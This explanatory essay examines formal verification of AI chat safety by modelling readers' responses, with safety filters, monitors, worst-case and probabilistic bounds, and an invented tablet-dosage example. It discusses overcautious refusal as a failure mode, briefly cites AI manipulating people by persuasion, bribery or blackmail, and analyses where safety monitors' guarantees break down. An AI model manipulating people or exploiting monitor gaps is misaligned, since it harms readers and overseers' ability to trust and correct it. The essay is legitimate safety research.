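# Including the people who read an AI's outputs in a formally verified model of its effects

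## What it means to include the reader in the verified system

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Engineers apply it to chip designs, aircraft controllers and operating systems, and several groups of researchers now want to apply it to advanced AI. Such a proof always relies on a model, and it shows that the system is safe provided the world behaves as the model describes. For a machine that flies or drives, much of the model is physics. An AI system that answers questions in text is a harder case, because its words have effects only when somebody reads them and does something. A proof that the answers will harm nobody therefore has to rest on a description of their readers, or at least on stated assumptions about them. It is still an open question whether anyone can write such a description, and how much a proof built on it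 would be worth.

### The plant and the feedback loop

The vocabulary comes from control engineering. A textbook chapter, Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, starts with a house that has a furnace and a thermostat. The house is the process, whose temperature is being controlled, and the furnace is the actuator, which can change that temperature. Together they are called the plant. The thermostat contains a sensor, which measures the room's temperature, and a controller, which compares the measurement with the setting and switches the furnace on or off. In the feedback loop, the furnace warms the room, the sensor measures the change, and the controller acts on the new reading. In the chapter's example, it is 50°F outside and the setting goes up from 55°F to 65°F at six in the morning. The furnace brings the house to 65°F and then cycles on and off around that value.

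Any promise about the room temperature depends largely on the plant, which here is the house and its furnace. An engineer who makes one has to know how fast the house loses heat, including when doors are open, and whether the furnace can produce more heat than the house loses on the worst day. The same thermostat would fail in a draughty house with a small furnace.

The Pearson chapter also has a footnote about a plant that includes a person. In the story, which is possibly apocryphal, a new employee at a nitroglycerin factory was told to keep a temperature reading below 300 degrees. His supervisor found the batch dangerously hot and the employee holding the thermometer under cold tap water, which kept the reading low as instructed. An engineer who had modelled the vessel and its cooling, and assumed the worker would cool the vessel when told to, would have judged the instruction safe.

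If a chatbot replaces the thermostat, the AI system is the controller and its text is the control signal. The plant is everything that turns the text into effects: the reader, the things the reader owns or can reach, and, in a medical case, the reader's body. The conversation is often the only sensor. The loop closes if the reader writes back, but the assistant gets no measurement if the reader shuts the laptop and goes to the medicine cabinet.

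### The three parts of a guaranteed-safe design

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "guaranteed safe" for a family of designs with three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs change the world. The safety specification states precisely which outcomes are unacceptable, or how probable they are allowed to be. The verifier is the procedure that proves whether the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does.

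Their appendix puts this formally. Let *S* be the set of states the world can be in, *A* the set of actions open to the AI, and *O* the set of things it can observe. A policy π takes the history of observations and actions so far and returns a probability distribution over the next action. The world model is a function

*m* : *S* × *A* → P(Δ(*O* × *S*)),

which takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what the AI observes next and what state the world is in afterwards. The safety specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, *m*), and the system has its guarantee if the result lies in a permitted range.

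A chatbot's actions are pieces of text. Text doesn't injure anyone directly, so most of what the world model *m* has to describe between the text appearing and someone getting hurt is what readers do. This part of *m* is the response model. The definition lets *m* return a set of distributions, which helps when a modeller cannot justify a single probability for a reader's behaviour.

The guarantee is only as reliable as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved over *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, that lower bound is about 90 per cent after a hundred steps. Engineers can use measurements to make ε small for a model of a furnace, but the size of ε for a model of readers is a large part of what is in dispute.

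### Specifications on outputs and specifications on outcomes

A verifier needs a world model to check a specification on outcomes, such as "nobody gets hurt," but not to check one on outputs, such as "the text contains no home address."

A verifier for outputs needs only the language model and a test that it can run on a text. For example, a sampling procedure in *BEAVER* (2025), a work on verifying language models, bounds the probability that the model's text passes the test. It starts with a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1, then draws a text and looks up the probability that the model gives to exactly that text. If the text passes, the procedure adds this probability to the lower bound; if the text fails, it subtracts the probability from the upper bound. If a text with probability 0.2 passes and another with probability 0.05 fails, the true probability of passing lies between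 0.2 and 0.95. Each new text narrows this range. The calculation can be exact because it does not involve a reader. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) lists correct formatting, the absence of leaked personal information and code without vulnerabilities among the constraints that *BEAVER* can handle.

A text can pass every test of its wording and still lead to an injury. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, argue that one cannot determine the consequences of an AI's outputs apart from how users respond to them. They compare two situations. In the first, a car is speeding towards stopped traffic. Accelerating now causes no immediate collision but may make one unavoidable a few seconds later. In the second, a child asks a chatbot for help with preparing food, and it tells the child to take a bowl. The child puts a metal one in the microwave. A reply that specified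 a microwave-safe bowl would have prevented this. A filter on wording would not catch "take a bowl", and most adults could act on it safely.

Dalrymple and colleagues face the same difficulty with a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. They write that formalising this requirement robustly would take a very detailed world model, because whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many facts about the world in complicated ways. They consider a weaker requirement, that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful. Checking this would require a reliable way to extract the system's beliefs, which is difficult when the system is a black box. It is also unclear whether some borderline advice counts as "harmful". One can substitute a proxy that is easier to measure, but a proxy that tracks harm well in ordinary use may stop doing so once an AI system optimises for it.

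Under the candidate definition in their appendix, an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than a default level, which the modeller sets for the context, and some alternative event would have led to a better outcome. For advice, the natural alternative is a different reply. To decide whether "take a bowl" harmed the child, one has to know what the child would have done after reading "take a microwave-safe bowl", or after a refusal. The response model must therefore cover how readers would respond to messages that the assistant never sends.

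It is still easy to leave the reader out. Dalrymple and colleagues give several examples of guaranteed-safe systems, including an agent that diagnoses diseases and recommends treatments. The world model they sketch for it consists of a model of the human body and a model of environmental factors, but it omits what the patient does with the recommendation. Their sketch for a self-driving car does include models of humans, and elsewhere in the paper they expect that many world models will have to describe human behaviour.

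### Why limits on machines leave a gap

One could try to avoid the problem by leaving the text alone and putting provable limits on the machines that do dangerous things. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose this in *Provably safe systems* because, they argue, an AI's computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions in the world. In their example, a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to synthesise the DNA and spreads the virus by drone. If DNA synthesisers and drones could not operate without a proof of safety, the plot would fail at several points, whatever the AI had persuaded anyone to do. The advantage is that nobody has to predict how the terrorists or the laboratory staff would behave. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that advanced AI could probably manipulate people by persuasion, bribery or blackmail. They therefore propose taking the most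 dangerous permissions, such as permission to launch a nuclear weapon, away from small groups of people and building the conditions for them into tamper-resistant hardware.

The remedy works where the harmful act has to pass through a machine that somebody can lock. A reader who swallows tablets acts directly, without such a machine. A dispenser that released at most eight tablets a day would partly extend the method to this case, but it would not stop the reader from buying a second packet at a shop, and few of the things that people do on advice involve a dispenser. Moon and Varshney, who prove limits on the actions of AI agents, state that their guarantee does not cover properties of content such as truthfulness and non-deception.

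Funding for guaranteed-safe designs has also moved towards problems that engineers can state in terms of machines. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, runs a programme on AI with mathematical guarantees. ARIA's updated *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* gives its work on mathematical tools £18 million that had been meant for fine-tuning machine-learning models. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, names cybersecurity as the field in which ARIA will demonstrate the tools. The choice is understandable, because nobody has a formula for good advice as short as the one for computer access, where, as Tegmark and Omohundro point out, it is quite easy to write down formally that nobody can get in without valid credentials.

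### Who counts as a reader, and what the model must say about one

From here on, "reader" means any person who receives the AI's output. This includes the user who typed the question, a bystander who sees the screen or hears the answer from a loudspeaker, and a later recipient who gets the answer in a forwarded screenshot or from a user who asked on their behalf. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all potential future effects that bear on the specification. If the specification is that nobody gets hurt, there is no principled reason to include only the user. The equations in Bajcsy and Fisac contain one human and one AI, so covering a forwarded message would require adding a second human, who may never have seen the question and cannot ask the assistant what it meant.

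For a single reader, Bajcsy and Fisac supply the pieces that a response model needs. The human has an internal state *z*ᴴ, made up of current beliefs and intents. The human has a set of possible actions, which includes typing a reply and also things outside the conversation, such as buying something online. A policy πᴴ leads from the internal state to an action. The next state of the world depends on the present state, the AI's output and the human's action:

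*s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜᴬᴵ, *a*ₜᴴ).

The human's internal state changes too, under the influence of the AI's output, the human's own action and whatever the human observes elsewhere.

The model must represent what the reader knows, intends and can do, and how the text changes the reader's knowledge and intentions. For example, a reader who has forgotten the two tablets she took at lunch will act differently on a sentence about dosage from one who remembers them. Someone who wants to relieve a headache and someone who wants to die may type the same question. The number of tablets a reader has also limits how many she can take. The reader's beliefs about the assistant matter too. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) warns of automation bias, the tendency of human operators to rely too heavily on a model's authoritative predictions even when these are flawed. In its discussion of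 robots, the roadmap also calls for world models that represent other minds, since people change their reactions as the robot moves.

The assistant can observe hardly any of this directly. In Bajcsy and Fisac's formalism, the AI generally has to estimate the human's internal state and policy from the interaction and any other observations. They define failure over the world and the human's internal state together, so psychological harm can count as a failure even when nothing else in the world has changed. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate, and suggest listing possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities.

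### An invented example

The following case is invented, and its numbers describe no real medicine. An adult asks an AI assistant how many tablets to take. Harm means that the adult takes more than 8 tablets in 24 hours. The assistant has three possible replies:

- **M0:** it declines to answer.
- **M1:** "One or two, repeat as needed."
- **M2:** "One now, at most four in 24 hours."

The adult may follow the reply, misread the number by a factor of two, ignore the limit, or overdose deliberately. For simplicity, the user is the only reader, and no other harm counts.

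In terms of the formal definition, the state of the world is the number of tablets the adult has taken in the past 24 hours, the actions are M0, M1 and M2, and the policy is the assistant's rule for picking one. An output specification might be "the text recommends no single dose above eight tablets". All three replies satisfy it, so a verifier that looked only at the text could not tell them apart. The outcome specification is that the count never goes above eight or, in a weaker version, that the probability of its going above eight is no more than some stated value. The verifier needs a response model to check M0 against this specification, just as it does for M1 and M2, because an adult who gets no answer still has the tablets. The analyst has yet to supply that model, and can do so by specifying either which reactions are possible after each reply or how probable each reaction is.

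## Theory: the reader as a worst case within stated limits

The analyst can list what the adult might do with the tablets without saying how likely each action is. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend treating people in general this way. They call it nondeterminism, a term from computer science, where a nondeterministic machine has several permitted next steps from the same state. A nondeterministic response model gives each person a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier must show that the specification holds for every one of them. "Nondeterministic" does not mean "random" here, although one behaviour in the set can still involve chance, such as "takes one tablet or two, depending on the toss of a coin".

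Their reason is the doubt, mentioned earlier, that a model of a person can be both accurate and readable. They point out that a program that predicted human behaviour accurately would itself be an artificial general intelligence, so the proof would depend on a component as hard to understand as the system being verified. A set of possible behaviours stays readable because it is much less specific. For example, anyone can check the model "The adult takes somewhere between no tablets and sixteen", and it is correct for every adult who owns sixteen tablets and cannot get more. Engineers can combine this loose kind of model with exact models of the hardware in the same proof.

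Bajcsy and Fisac see two further advantages. An analysis that never ranks behaviours by likelihood is harder to misuse for manipulation, since it does not predict which message will influence which reader. A large set can also cover people whose behaviour differs from the dominant patterns in the training data.

### The game between the assistant and the reader

In Bajcsy and Fisac's formalism, the set of behaviours belongs to an opponent in a game. To the world state *s* and the human's internal state *z*ᴴ, the game adds an internal state of the AI, *z*ᴬᴵ. The AI has direct access only to *z*ᴬᴵ, which for a chatbot can be a numerical encoding of the conversation so far. It changes with every round:

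*z*ᴬᴵₜ₊₁ = *f*ᴬᴵ(*z*ᴬᴵₜ, *a*ᴬᴵₜ, *a*ᴴₜ, *o*ᴬᴵₜ),

where *a*ᴬᴵ and *a*ᴴ are the two players' actions and *o*ᴬᴵ is anything the AI observes about the world beyond the conversation. The internal state implicitly encodes which states of the world, and which states of mind in the reader, are possible given what the AI knows. The rest of the analysis uses *z*ᴬᴵ alone, because the assistant has nothing else to go on when it chooses its words. It is written *z* below.

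The action bound *Â*(*z*) is the set of human actions that the analysis treats as possible when the AI's internal state is *z*. At its widest, it contains everything a human could do. A designer can narrow it towards normal conduct, for instance by excluding harmful actions that people take knowing the consequences. The idea comes from engineering, where a system's "operational design domain" is the set of conditions under which it should work safely. In analyses of aircraft collision avoidance, the domain limits the thrust and angle of attack that each aircraft can apply.

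The true failure set contains every combination of world and human state in which a critical need of the human goes unmet, such as through injury or financial ruin. A driver-assistance system can detect a collision directly, but a chatbot that has written something demeaning may never learn how the reader took it. Bajcsy and Fisac therefore have the AI avoid an inferred failure set *F*ᴬᴵ instead, which contains the AI's internal states in which it assesses that the system may be in failure. This set can come from rules written by designers, common sense already present in a trained model, what a user discloses, such as an allergy, and what the AI infers about a user over time.

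The safe set is the set of internal states from which some AI policy keeps *z* out of *F*ᴬᴵ for ever, whatever the human does within the bound. To compute it, one needs a safety margin ℓ(*z*), a number that is negative inside the failure set and zero or more outside it. The value of a starting state *z*₀ is then

*V*(*z*₀) = max over AI policies of [ min over human policies of ( min over times *t* ≥ 0 of ℓ(*z*ₜ) ) ].

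The innermost minimum finds the moment when the interaction comes closest to failure. The minimum over human policies finds the permitted reader who brings it closest, and the maximum finds the AI policy that does best against that reader. A state is in the safe set if its value is zero or more.

Nobody can try out every infinite conversation, so the calculation works one round at a time, with a recursive equation:

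*V*(*z*) = max over *a*ᴬᴵ of [ min over *a*ᴴ in *Â*(*z*) of ( min { ℓ(*z*), E[*V*(*z*′)] } ) ].

Here *z*′ is the AI's internal state after the round, and E is an average over what the AI might observe. The value of the present state is the smaller of the current margin and the expected value of the next state, assuming the AI makes its best move and the human makes the worst permitted one.

This illustration uses the child with the microwave and invented margins of −1 for a metal bowl in a running microwave and +1 for everything else. The reply "take a bowl" is worth −1 because the bound includes a child who picks the metal one. The reply "take a microwave-safe bowl" is worth +1 if the bound contains only children who follow a specific instruction and can tell which bowls qualify. The maximum then selects the longer reply. The bound has to depend on what the child has just read, because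 otherwise the metal bowl would be possible after both replies and both would be worth −1. In Bajcsy and Fisac's equation, *Â*(*z*) depends on the state before the AI's move, so the child's choice of bowl has to belong to the following round, when *z* includes the reply.

### The safety filter and Theorem 1

An AI that always played the safest move in this game would be of little use to anyone. Bajcsy and Fisac therefore leave the ordinary system, which they call the task policy, in charge and put a safety filter between it and the reader. The filter has three parts:

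- **Fallback policy:** a way of acting that aims only to avoid failure, without regard to the task.
- **Safety monitor:** a function Δ(*z*, *a*) that checks whether the fallback could still keep the system safe after the proposed output *a*. A negative result means that it could not.
- **Intervention scheme:** a rule that lets the output through if it passes the check and otherwise substitutes one that does, such as the fallback's own.

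*Theorem 1* concerns a system with a world model *f*ᴬᴵ and such a filter. It assumes that the monitor approves the fallback in the starting state, Δ(*z*₀, fallback(*z*₀)) ≥ 0, that every output goes through the filter, and that every human action lies within *Â*(*z*). Under these assumptions, *z* never enters *F*ᴬᴵ, whatever the task policy proposes. The monitor must also accurately predict whether the fallback will succeed, a condition that is implicit in the theorem's statement and made explicit in the text after it.

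The argument is by induction. At the start, the fallback would work. If the filter lets an output through, the monitor has established that the fallback will still work afterwards, however the human responds within the bound. If the filter blocks the output, it uses the fallback, which was known to work. Either way, the next round begins in a state from which the fallback works, and the same reasoning applies.

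The theorem's main attraction is that it holds regardless of how the task policy was produced or whether anyone understands it. A developer could replace the language model with a newer one and keep the guarantee, provided the monitor remained accurate for the new model's internal states. The fallback does not have to be especially good either, but a poor one can recover from fewer states, so the filter has to intervene more often. Solving the game exactly would give the best possible filter, which intervenes only when necessary. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) applies the same three parts to guardrails for generative AI, with a fallback obtained by optimising a safety value.

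### What the theorem leaves unprotected

The theorem's conclusion is about *z*, the AI's own internal state. Suppose the adult reads a reply about tablets, closes the laptop, takes twelve and ends up in hospital. The assistant receives no further input, so its internal state stays outside *F*ᴬᴵ, and the theorem's conclusion holds despite the harm to the adult.

A proof about the adult also needs the premise that *z* is in the inferred failure set whenever the world is in the true one. The cautious way to guarantee this is to count *z* as a failure whenever the AI cannot rule out that somebody has come to harm. Bajcsy and Fisac's wording, "may be in failure", permits this reading. But an assistant that has just answered a question about tablets can hardly ever rule out an overdose. Under the cautious reading, *z* would be in the inferred failure set soon after almost any reply, and the safe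 set would be close to empty.

A better model would be of limited help. Bajcsy and Fisac offer what they call anecdotal evidence that language models can recognise hazards by common sense. They gave GPT-4 a conversation in which an assistant tells a user, whose parents are out, to make popcorn in a bowl covered with a plate. GPT-4 answered that the bowl or the plate might not be microwave-safe and that steam might build up. Models have improved greatly since GPT-4, but none could tell from this transcript what the bowl was made of.

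Averaging over observations in the recursive equation creates a separate problem. Suppose that after a reply and the worst permitted reaction to it, the AI makes one of two equally likely observations. One leads to a state of value 3 and the other to a state of value −1. The average is 1, so the equation counts the reply as safe, even though half the time the worst permitted reader can then force a failure. Theorem 1 guarantees safety at all times, not on average, so its monitor has to take the minimum over possible observations as well. This change is simple in theory, but the designer then has to bound the observations in addition to the readers.

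An accurate monitor is also hard to build. In practice a designer would train the fallback and the monitor by machine learning, and both would be approximations. Bajcsy and Fisac propose to combine them with statistical methods that give high-confidence guarantees. They concede in their broader impact statement that, because learned models are approximate, the field will probably be limited to statistical assurances for the foreseeable future. They contrast these with the "if–then" certificates of other branches of engineering, under which a catastrophe is impossible as long as the stated assumptions hold. If a filter worked in 99.9 per cent of conversations and a service handled a million of them a day, the filter would fail in a thousand a day, even if every reader stayed inside the bound.

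Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, come to a similar conclusion from work with deployed systems. They define an admissible output as one that keeps the interaction in a safe set for every value of an uncertain term, which includes the user's behaviour:

*A*safe(*s*) = { *a* : *f*(*s*, *a*, ξ) is in the safe set for all ξ in Ξ }.

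This definition again takes the worst case over readers, for a single step, with Ξ as the bound. Ramnauth and colleagues have used the accompanying framework for small talk, for autism therapy at home and for calming pupils in schools. Although their definition includes the reader, the check in the version they built runs mainly on features of the proposed reply and of the conversation so far. For example, a reply to a frustrated user may need an empathy score of at least 0.5, with some tolerance. They propose simulating what the user might do next as an extension. They claim no absolute formal guarantee, because the system can only estimate the state of the interaction and social norms are difficult to turn into tests.

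### The worst-case solution of the tablet example

For the adult with the tablets, the safety margin is 8 minus the number taken in 24 hours. Suppose the adult has taken none so far and owns a packet of sixteen. The table gives the highest number of tablets each reply permits under three action bounds.

| Reply | Adult follows it or misreads the number by a factor of two | Adult may also ignore the limit | Adult may do anything |
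|---|---|---|---|
| M0: declines to answer | Not determined | Not determined | 16 |
| M1: "One or two, repeat as needed." | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| M2: "One now, at most four in 24 hours." | 8 | 16 | 16 |

If the adult may do anything, a deliberate overdose is possible after every reply, so all three replies fail with a margin of −8. Declining is the obvious fallback for a chatbot, but it fails too, so no starting state satisfies the premise of Theorem 1. The theorem is still true, but it applies to no case. A car that brakes in time reaches a safe state where it can stay, whereas a chatbot that stops talking leaves the adult alone with the packet and still able to overdose.

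M2 passes under the narrowest bound in the table. An adult who follows it takes at most four tablets, and one who doubles the number takes at most eight, which still does not count as harm. M1 fails even when the adult reads it correctly, because two tablets repeated as needed can add up to the whole packet. A verifier with this bound would distinguish two replies that both meet the output specification, "no single dose above eight tablets".

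The bound doesn't settle whether M0 passes, because a refusal contains no number to follow or misread. The analyst has to specify separately what an adult without advice may do. M0 passes if the adult reads a limit of four on the packet and keeps to it, but fails if the adult may guess. The safety of a refusal therefore depends on the reader's other sources of information, and calling it the cautious option assumes something about those sources.

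M2's pass is also fragile because its margin is zero. M2 would fail if a reader misread the limit by a factor of three and took twelve tablets, or if an adult took two tablets at lunch, forgot them and then doubled the limit, for a total of ten. Both mistakes are plausible, and the proof holds only because the analyst left them out.

The size of the packet, by contrast, is a physical limit. If it held eight tablets and the adult could get no more, all three replies would pass under every bound in the table, including the one that allows for deliberate overdose. The thrust limits in the aircraft analysis are also physical, since the engines set them whatever the pilot intends. The assistant seldom knows how many tablets a person has, and nothing physical enforces a limit on what that person will choose to do.

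### Too wide or too narrow

The table shows that when the bound is wide, no reply satisfies the guarantee. A narrow bound makes a guarantee possible, but only by assuming that readers stay within it, and much of the risk is then that they won't.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety they would give if they worked. At the top they put specifications that hold in every possible world and so need no world model. They suggest that this suits some properties of sensors, but that nobody will reach such rigour for social phenomena. In control engineering, Bajcsy and Fisac report that rigidly pessimistic assumptions about people often make machines overcautious even in ordinary encounters. Ramnauth and colleagues treat having no admissible output as a normal event for which the system needs a plan, such as generating another reply, deferring, or using a default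 action. The plan keeps the conversation going, but a default action from outside the admissible set has no guarantee.

If a proof that assumes a narrow bound on readers' behavior is sound, harm can come only from readers who leave the bound, so the probability of harm is at most the probability that a reader leaves it. This result is useful if the second probability is known, but a nondeterministic model omits it by design. That probability is not always negligible, since aircraft makers have made assumptions about pilots that failed with fatal results.

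Bajcsy and Fisac suggest that a designer might set the bound to exclude people who knowingly harm themselves. In the tablet example, this rules out the deliberate overdose and makes a guarantee possible. But one of the harms that motivate their paper is a chatbot dialogue that fuelled a person's thoughts of self-harm. A guarantee that excludes this reader may be valid and still leave out much of the harm the public would expect a safe assistant to prevent.

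One option is to let the bound vary. Since *Â*(*z*) depends on the AI's internal state, it can be narrow for someone who mentions a headache and wide for someone who sounds desperate. This uses information from the conversation, so it is better than a single bound for everyone. But it works only for readers whose messages show that they are at risk. If someone who wants to die types the same question as someone with a headache, the assistant applies the narrow bound to both.

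Another remedy is to check the assumption during use. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues call for monitors that test whether the world model's assumptions still hold and trigger a backup action if they do not. A car can usually detect that it has left the area for which its maps are valid before anything goes wrong. But when a reader ignores the limit on tablets, almost no time separates the breach from the harm, and the assistant detects neither. Assumptions about people can also become false over time. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous vehicles as they get used to them, which would undermine a safety record from earlier miles. Readers who come to trust an assistant may likewise stop checking its answers against the packet.

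### Harm measured against what would have happened anyway

The empty guarantee may seem to result from a badly chosen specification. If an adult is determined to overdose and would do so whatever the reply, it seems wrong to count the overdose against M2. The specification could instead count a reply as harmful only if it made things worse than they would have been without it.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, make this comparison precise. They choose a default action, such as giving no treatment, and measure an action's harm by how much better off the person would have been under the default, counting only the cases in which that is true. In their example, half of the patients with a disease die if untreated. The first treatment cures 60 per cent and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. The second cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. With either treatment,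 80 per cent survive. The first treatment kills nobody who would have lived without it, so its harm is zero. Of the 20 per cent killed by the second, half would have survived untreated, so its harm is 0.1.

If refusal is the default action, M2 does no harm under this definition to the determined adult, who takes sixteen tablets either way. Refusals never count as harm either, because an action cannot be worse than itself. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) object to exempting the default action in this way. A doctor may follow the clinical guidelines, the natural default, and prescribe a drug to which the patient has a rare and terrible reaction. Beckers et al. argue that the doctor has clearly harmed the patient, but that this does not count as harm under a definition based on the default action.

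Their own definition, which is the source of the one in Dalrymple and colleagues' appendix, uses a default level of well-being and a better alternative instead of a default action. Under this definition, a refusal can be harmful. If the default is that the adult stays uninjured, and the adult guesses a dose of twelve after M0 but would have taken four after M2, M0 did harm.

The definition also covers harms that would have happened another way. In one of Beckers and colleagues' examples, a military drone bombs a refugee camp by mistake, just before rebels would have killed everyone in it. A plain comparison with what would have happened without the bombing finds no harm, since the refugees die either way. Under their account, the bombing is still the cause of the deaths, because one may hold fixed the fact that the rebels never attacked. The equivalent for an assistant is a reader who overdoses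 by following M1's advice, but who would have found the same bad advice on a forum if M1 had refused. The causal definition counts this as harm by M1 even though the plain comparison doesn't, which seems right because M1 gave the advice.

However, someone must choose two inputs to the causal definition. One is the default level. Beckers and colleagues discuss a customer who leaves no tip. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, the default is to receive one, so the waiter has been harmed, but this is not the case in much of Europe. They regard this flexibility as a strength because it shows where people disagree. In a safety case it is also a weakness, because a developer could set the default so low that no reply would count as harming anyone.

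The other input is the list of alternatives. In another of their examples, a self-driving car avoids a crash with a stationary car by swerving into a fence, which injures its occupant, Bob, but less badly than the crash would have. If the only alternative was to do nothing, the manufacturer can say that the car prevented something worse. Bob adds a third option, that the car could have alerted him, and claims he would then have escaped unhurt. If he is right about his driving, the injury counts as strict harm under the definition. A car has few options, but an assistant can choose among all the texts it could write, so for almost any injury that follows advice, someone can think of a sentence that would have prevented it.

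Applying the new definition in the worst-case analysis is a harder test. The response model must now list pairs of reactions: what the adult does after M2 and what the same adult would have done after M0, the refusal. If every pair is possible, one possible adult takes nothing after M0 and sixteen tablets after M2, so M2 still fails. If refusal is the default action, then only refusal is certain to pass, and the verifier would approve an assistant that never answers. Under the causal definition, refusal fails too, because another possible adult takes sixteen tablets after M0 and four after M2.

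For M2 to pass, the analyst must exclude some pairs, for example by assuming that nobody who would stay within eight tablets after a refusal goes above eight after M2. This improves on the earlier bound, because it is at least credible that a sentence with a clear limit in it drives nobody to exceed eight, whereas the assumption that nobody overdoses deliberately is plainly false. But the new assumption is harder to check. Richens and colleagues stress that outcome statistics alone cannot identify such counterfactuals, which is why their two treatments look the same in the survival figures. Suppose that one adult in a hundred overdoses after M0 and one in a hundred after M2. They may be the same people, in which case M2 harmed nobody, or different people, in which case it harmed everyone who overdosed after reading it. No experiment can settle this directly, because the same person cannot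 both receive M2 and not receive it.

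## Theory: the reader as a probability distribution, or a set of them

M2, "One now, at most four in 24 hours", failed the worst-case analysis because an adult might triple the number or overdose on purpose, however rarely either happens. A probabilistic response model attaches a probability to each reaction. The verifier can then use the weaker specification, which caps the probability of harm at one in a thousand, or whatever figure the public will tolerate. M2 can meet this specification even though some people overdose deliberately. But somebody has to supply the probabilities and explain what they are probabilities of.

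### Three sources of uncertainty

Suppose readers fall into types, written θ, such as careful, forgetful or in despair. The probability of harm after a reply *m* is a sum over the types:

P(harm | *m*) = Σ P(θ) × P(harm | *m*, θ).

P(θ) is the share of readers who are of type θ, and P(harm | *m*, θ) is the probability that a reader of that type comes to harm given *m*.

P(harm | *m*, θ) covers chance variation in one reader. The same forgetful woman may remember her lunchtime dose on Monday and forget it on Tuesday, and her type alone is not enough to predict which she will do on a given day. P(θ) covers differences between readers, and the assistant can reduce this uncertainty by asking a question. The response model itself is wrong if some of these numbers are wrong or a type is missing from the list. A missing type does not show up in the formula, because the listed shares add up to one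 either way.

*A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019) gives an example that contains all three. A robot crosses a room in which a person is walking. Its model assumes that the person is heading for one of two destinations, and that their walking direction varies randomly around the straight line to it. In the test, the person headed for a third place, midway between the two. A standard Bayesian predictor, which updates the probabilities of the two destinations as it observes the person's movement, put too little probability on the ground straight ahead of the person, and the robot's plan led to a collision. More observation could not have corrected the model, because it did not include the true destination.

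### How model error accumulates over a conversation

The bound of (1 − ε)ⁿ from Dalrymple and colleagues deals with error in the model. To derive it, let *C*ₜ be the event that the reader's reaction at exchange *t* is one that the model allows. The proof shows that the specification holds if *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on up to *C*ₙ all occur. The probability that they all occur is a product:

P(*C*₁) × P(*C*₂ | *C*₁) × … × P(*C*ₙ | *C*₁, …, *C*ₙ₋₁).

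If each factor is at least 1 − ε, the product is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

For a conversation of 50 exchanges, ε = 0.01 gives about 0.61 and ε = 0.001 gives about 0.95. With ε = 0.001, a service with a million such conversations could have as many as 49,000 to which its proof did not apply, though most readers who surprise the model come to no harm. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) apply the same calculation to harm itself and find that 25 actions, each with a harm probability of 0.1, lead to harm with probability 0.93.

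Each factor in the product assumes that the model has been right so far, so ε must bound the chance of an error given that history. Independent errors satisfy this condition, but a low average error rate does not ensure it. Suppose the analyst knows only that at each exchange the model is wrong in 1 per cent of conversations. The errors might all fall in different conversations, in which case half of the conversations would contain one, so the analyst can guarantee only 0.5 rather than 0.61. If the same 1 per cent of readers depart from the model every time, the model holds throughout the other 99 per cent of conversations.

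The error rate can also rise within a conversation as the reader comes to trust the assistant, so an ε measured on opening exchanges would be too low for later ones. ε depends on which replies the assistant sends, too. An assistant that searches for replies the model rates as safe and useful will tend to find those the model overrates.

An action bound is wrong if the reader does something outside it. When the model is a probability distribution, a single reaction seldom proves it wrong, so the analyst can instead require that, at each exchange, the true probability of any event differs from the modelled one by at most ε. A standard construction then pairs the real reader with the modelled one so that their reactions first differ with probability at most ε at each exchange. Over n exchanges, the true probability of harm is therefore at most the modelled probability plus 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the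 verifier has proved a harm probability of 0.001 over 50 exchanges and ε is also 0.001, this bound is about 0.05, nearly all of it allowance for model error.

Reducing that allowance to one in a thousand would require an ε of about one in 50,000. By a common rule of thumb in statistics, an analyst would need some 150,000 independent exchanges without a departure to claim this with 95 per cent confidence, and would have to be able to recognise a departure when it happened. Shortening the conversation is easier. With ε = 0.01, ten exchanges give about 0.90. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests certifying a system for a limited time and moving it to a safe mode if nobody can renew the certificate, but silence would not be a safe mode for the adult with the tablets.

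### Sets of distributions

An analyst may know that harm after M2 is rare without knowing how rare. Economists and philosophers call uncertainty Knightian when there is no basis for expressing it as a probability. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to handle both Knightian uncertainty and uncertainty that can be expressed as a probability. Their nondeterministic treatment of people can represent both, since the behaviours in the set can themselves be probability distributions.

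*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that such a model can be imprecise as long as it is a sound over-approximation, meaning it is wide enough to include the real behaviour.

If 𝒫 is the set of distributions, the probabilistic specification becomes

max over P in 𝒫 of P(harm | *m*) ≤ the tolerated level.

The calculation therefore averages over chance and takes the worst case over what the analyst doesn't know. A set containing one distribution is an ordinary probabilistic model. At the other extreme, the set of all distributions over the permitted actions has the same worst case as the action bound, because one of those distributions puts all the probability on the most harmful permitted action. The modeller can also choose a set between these extremes.

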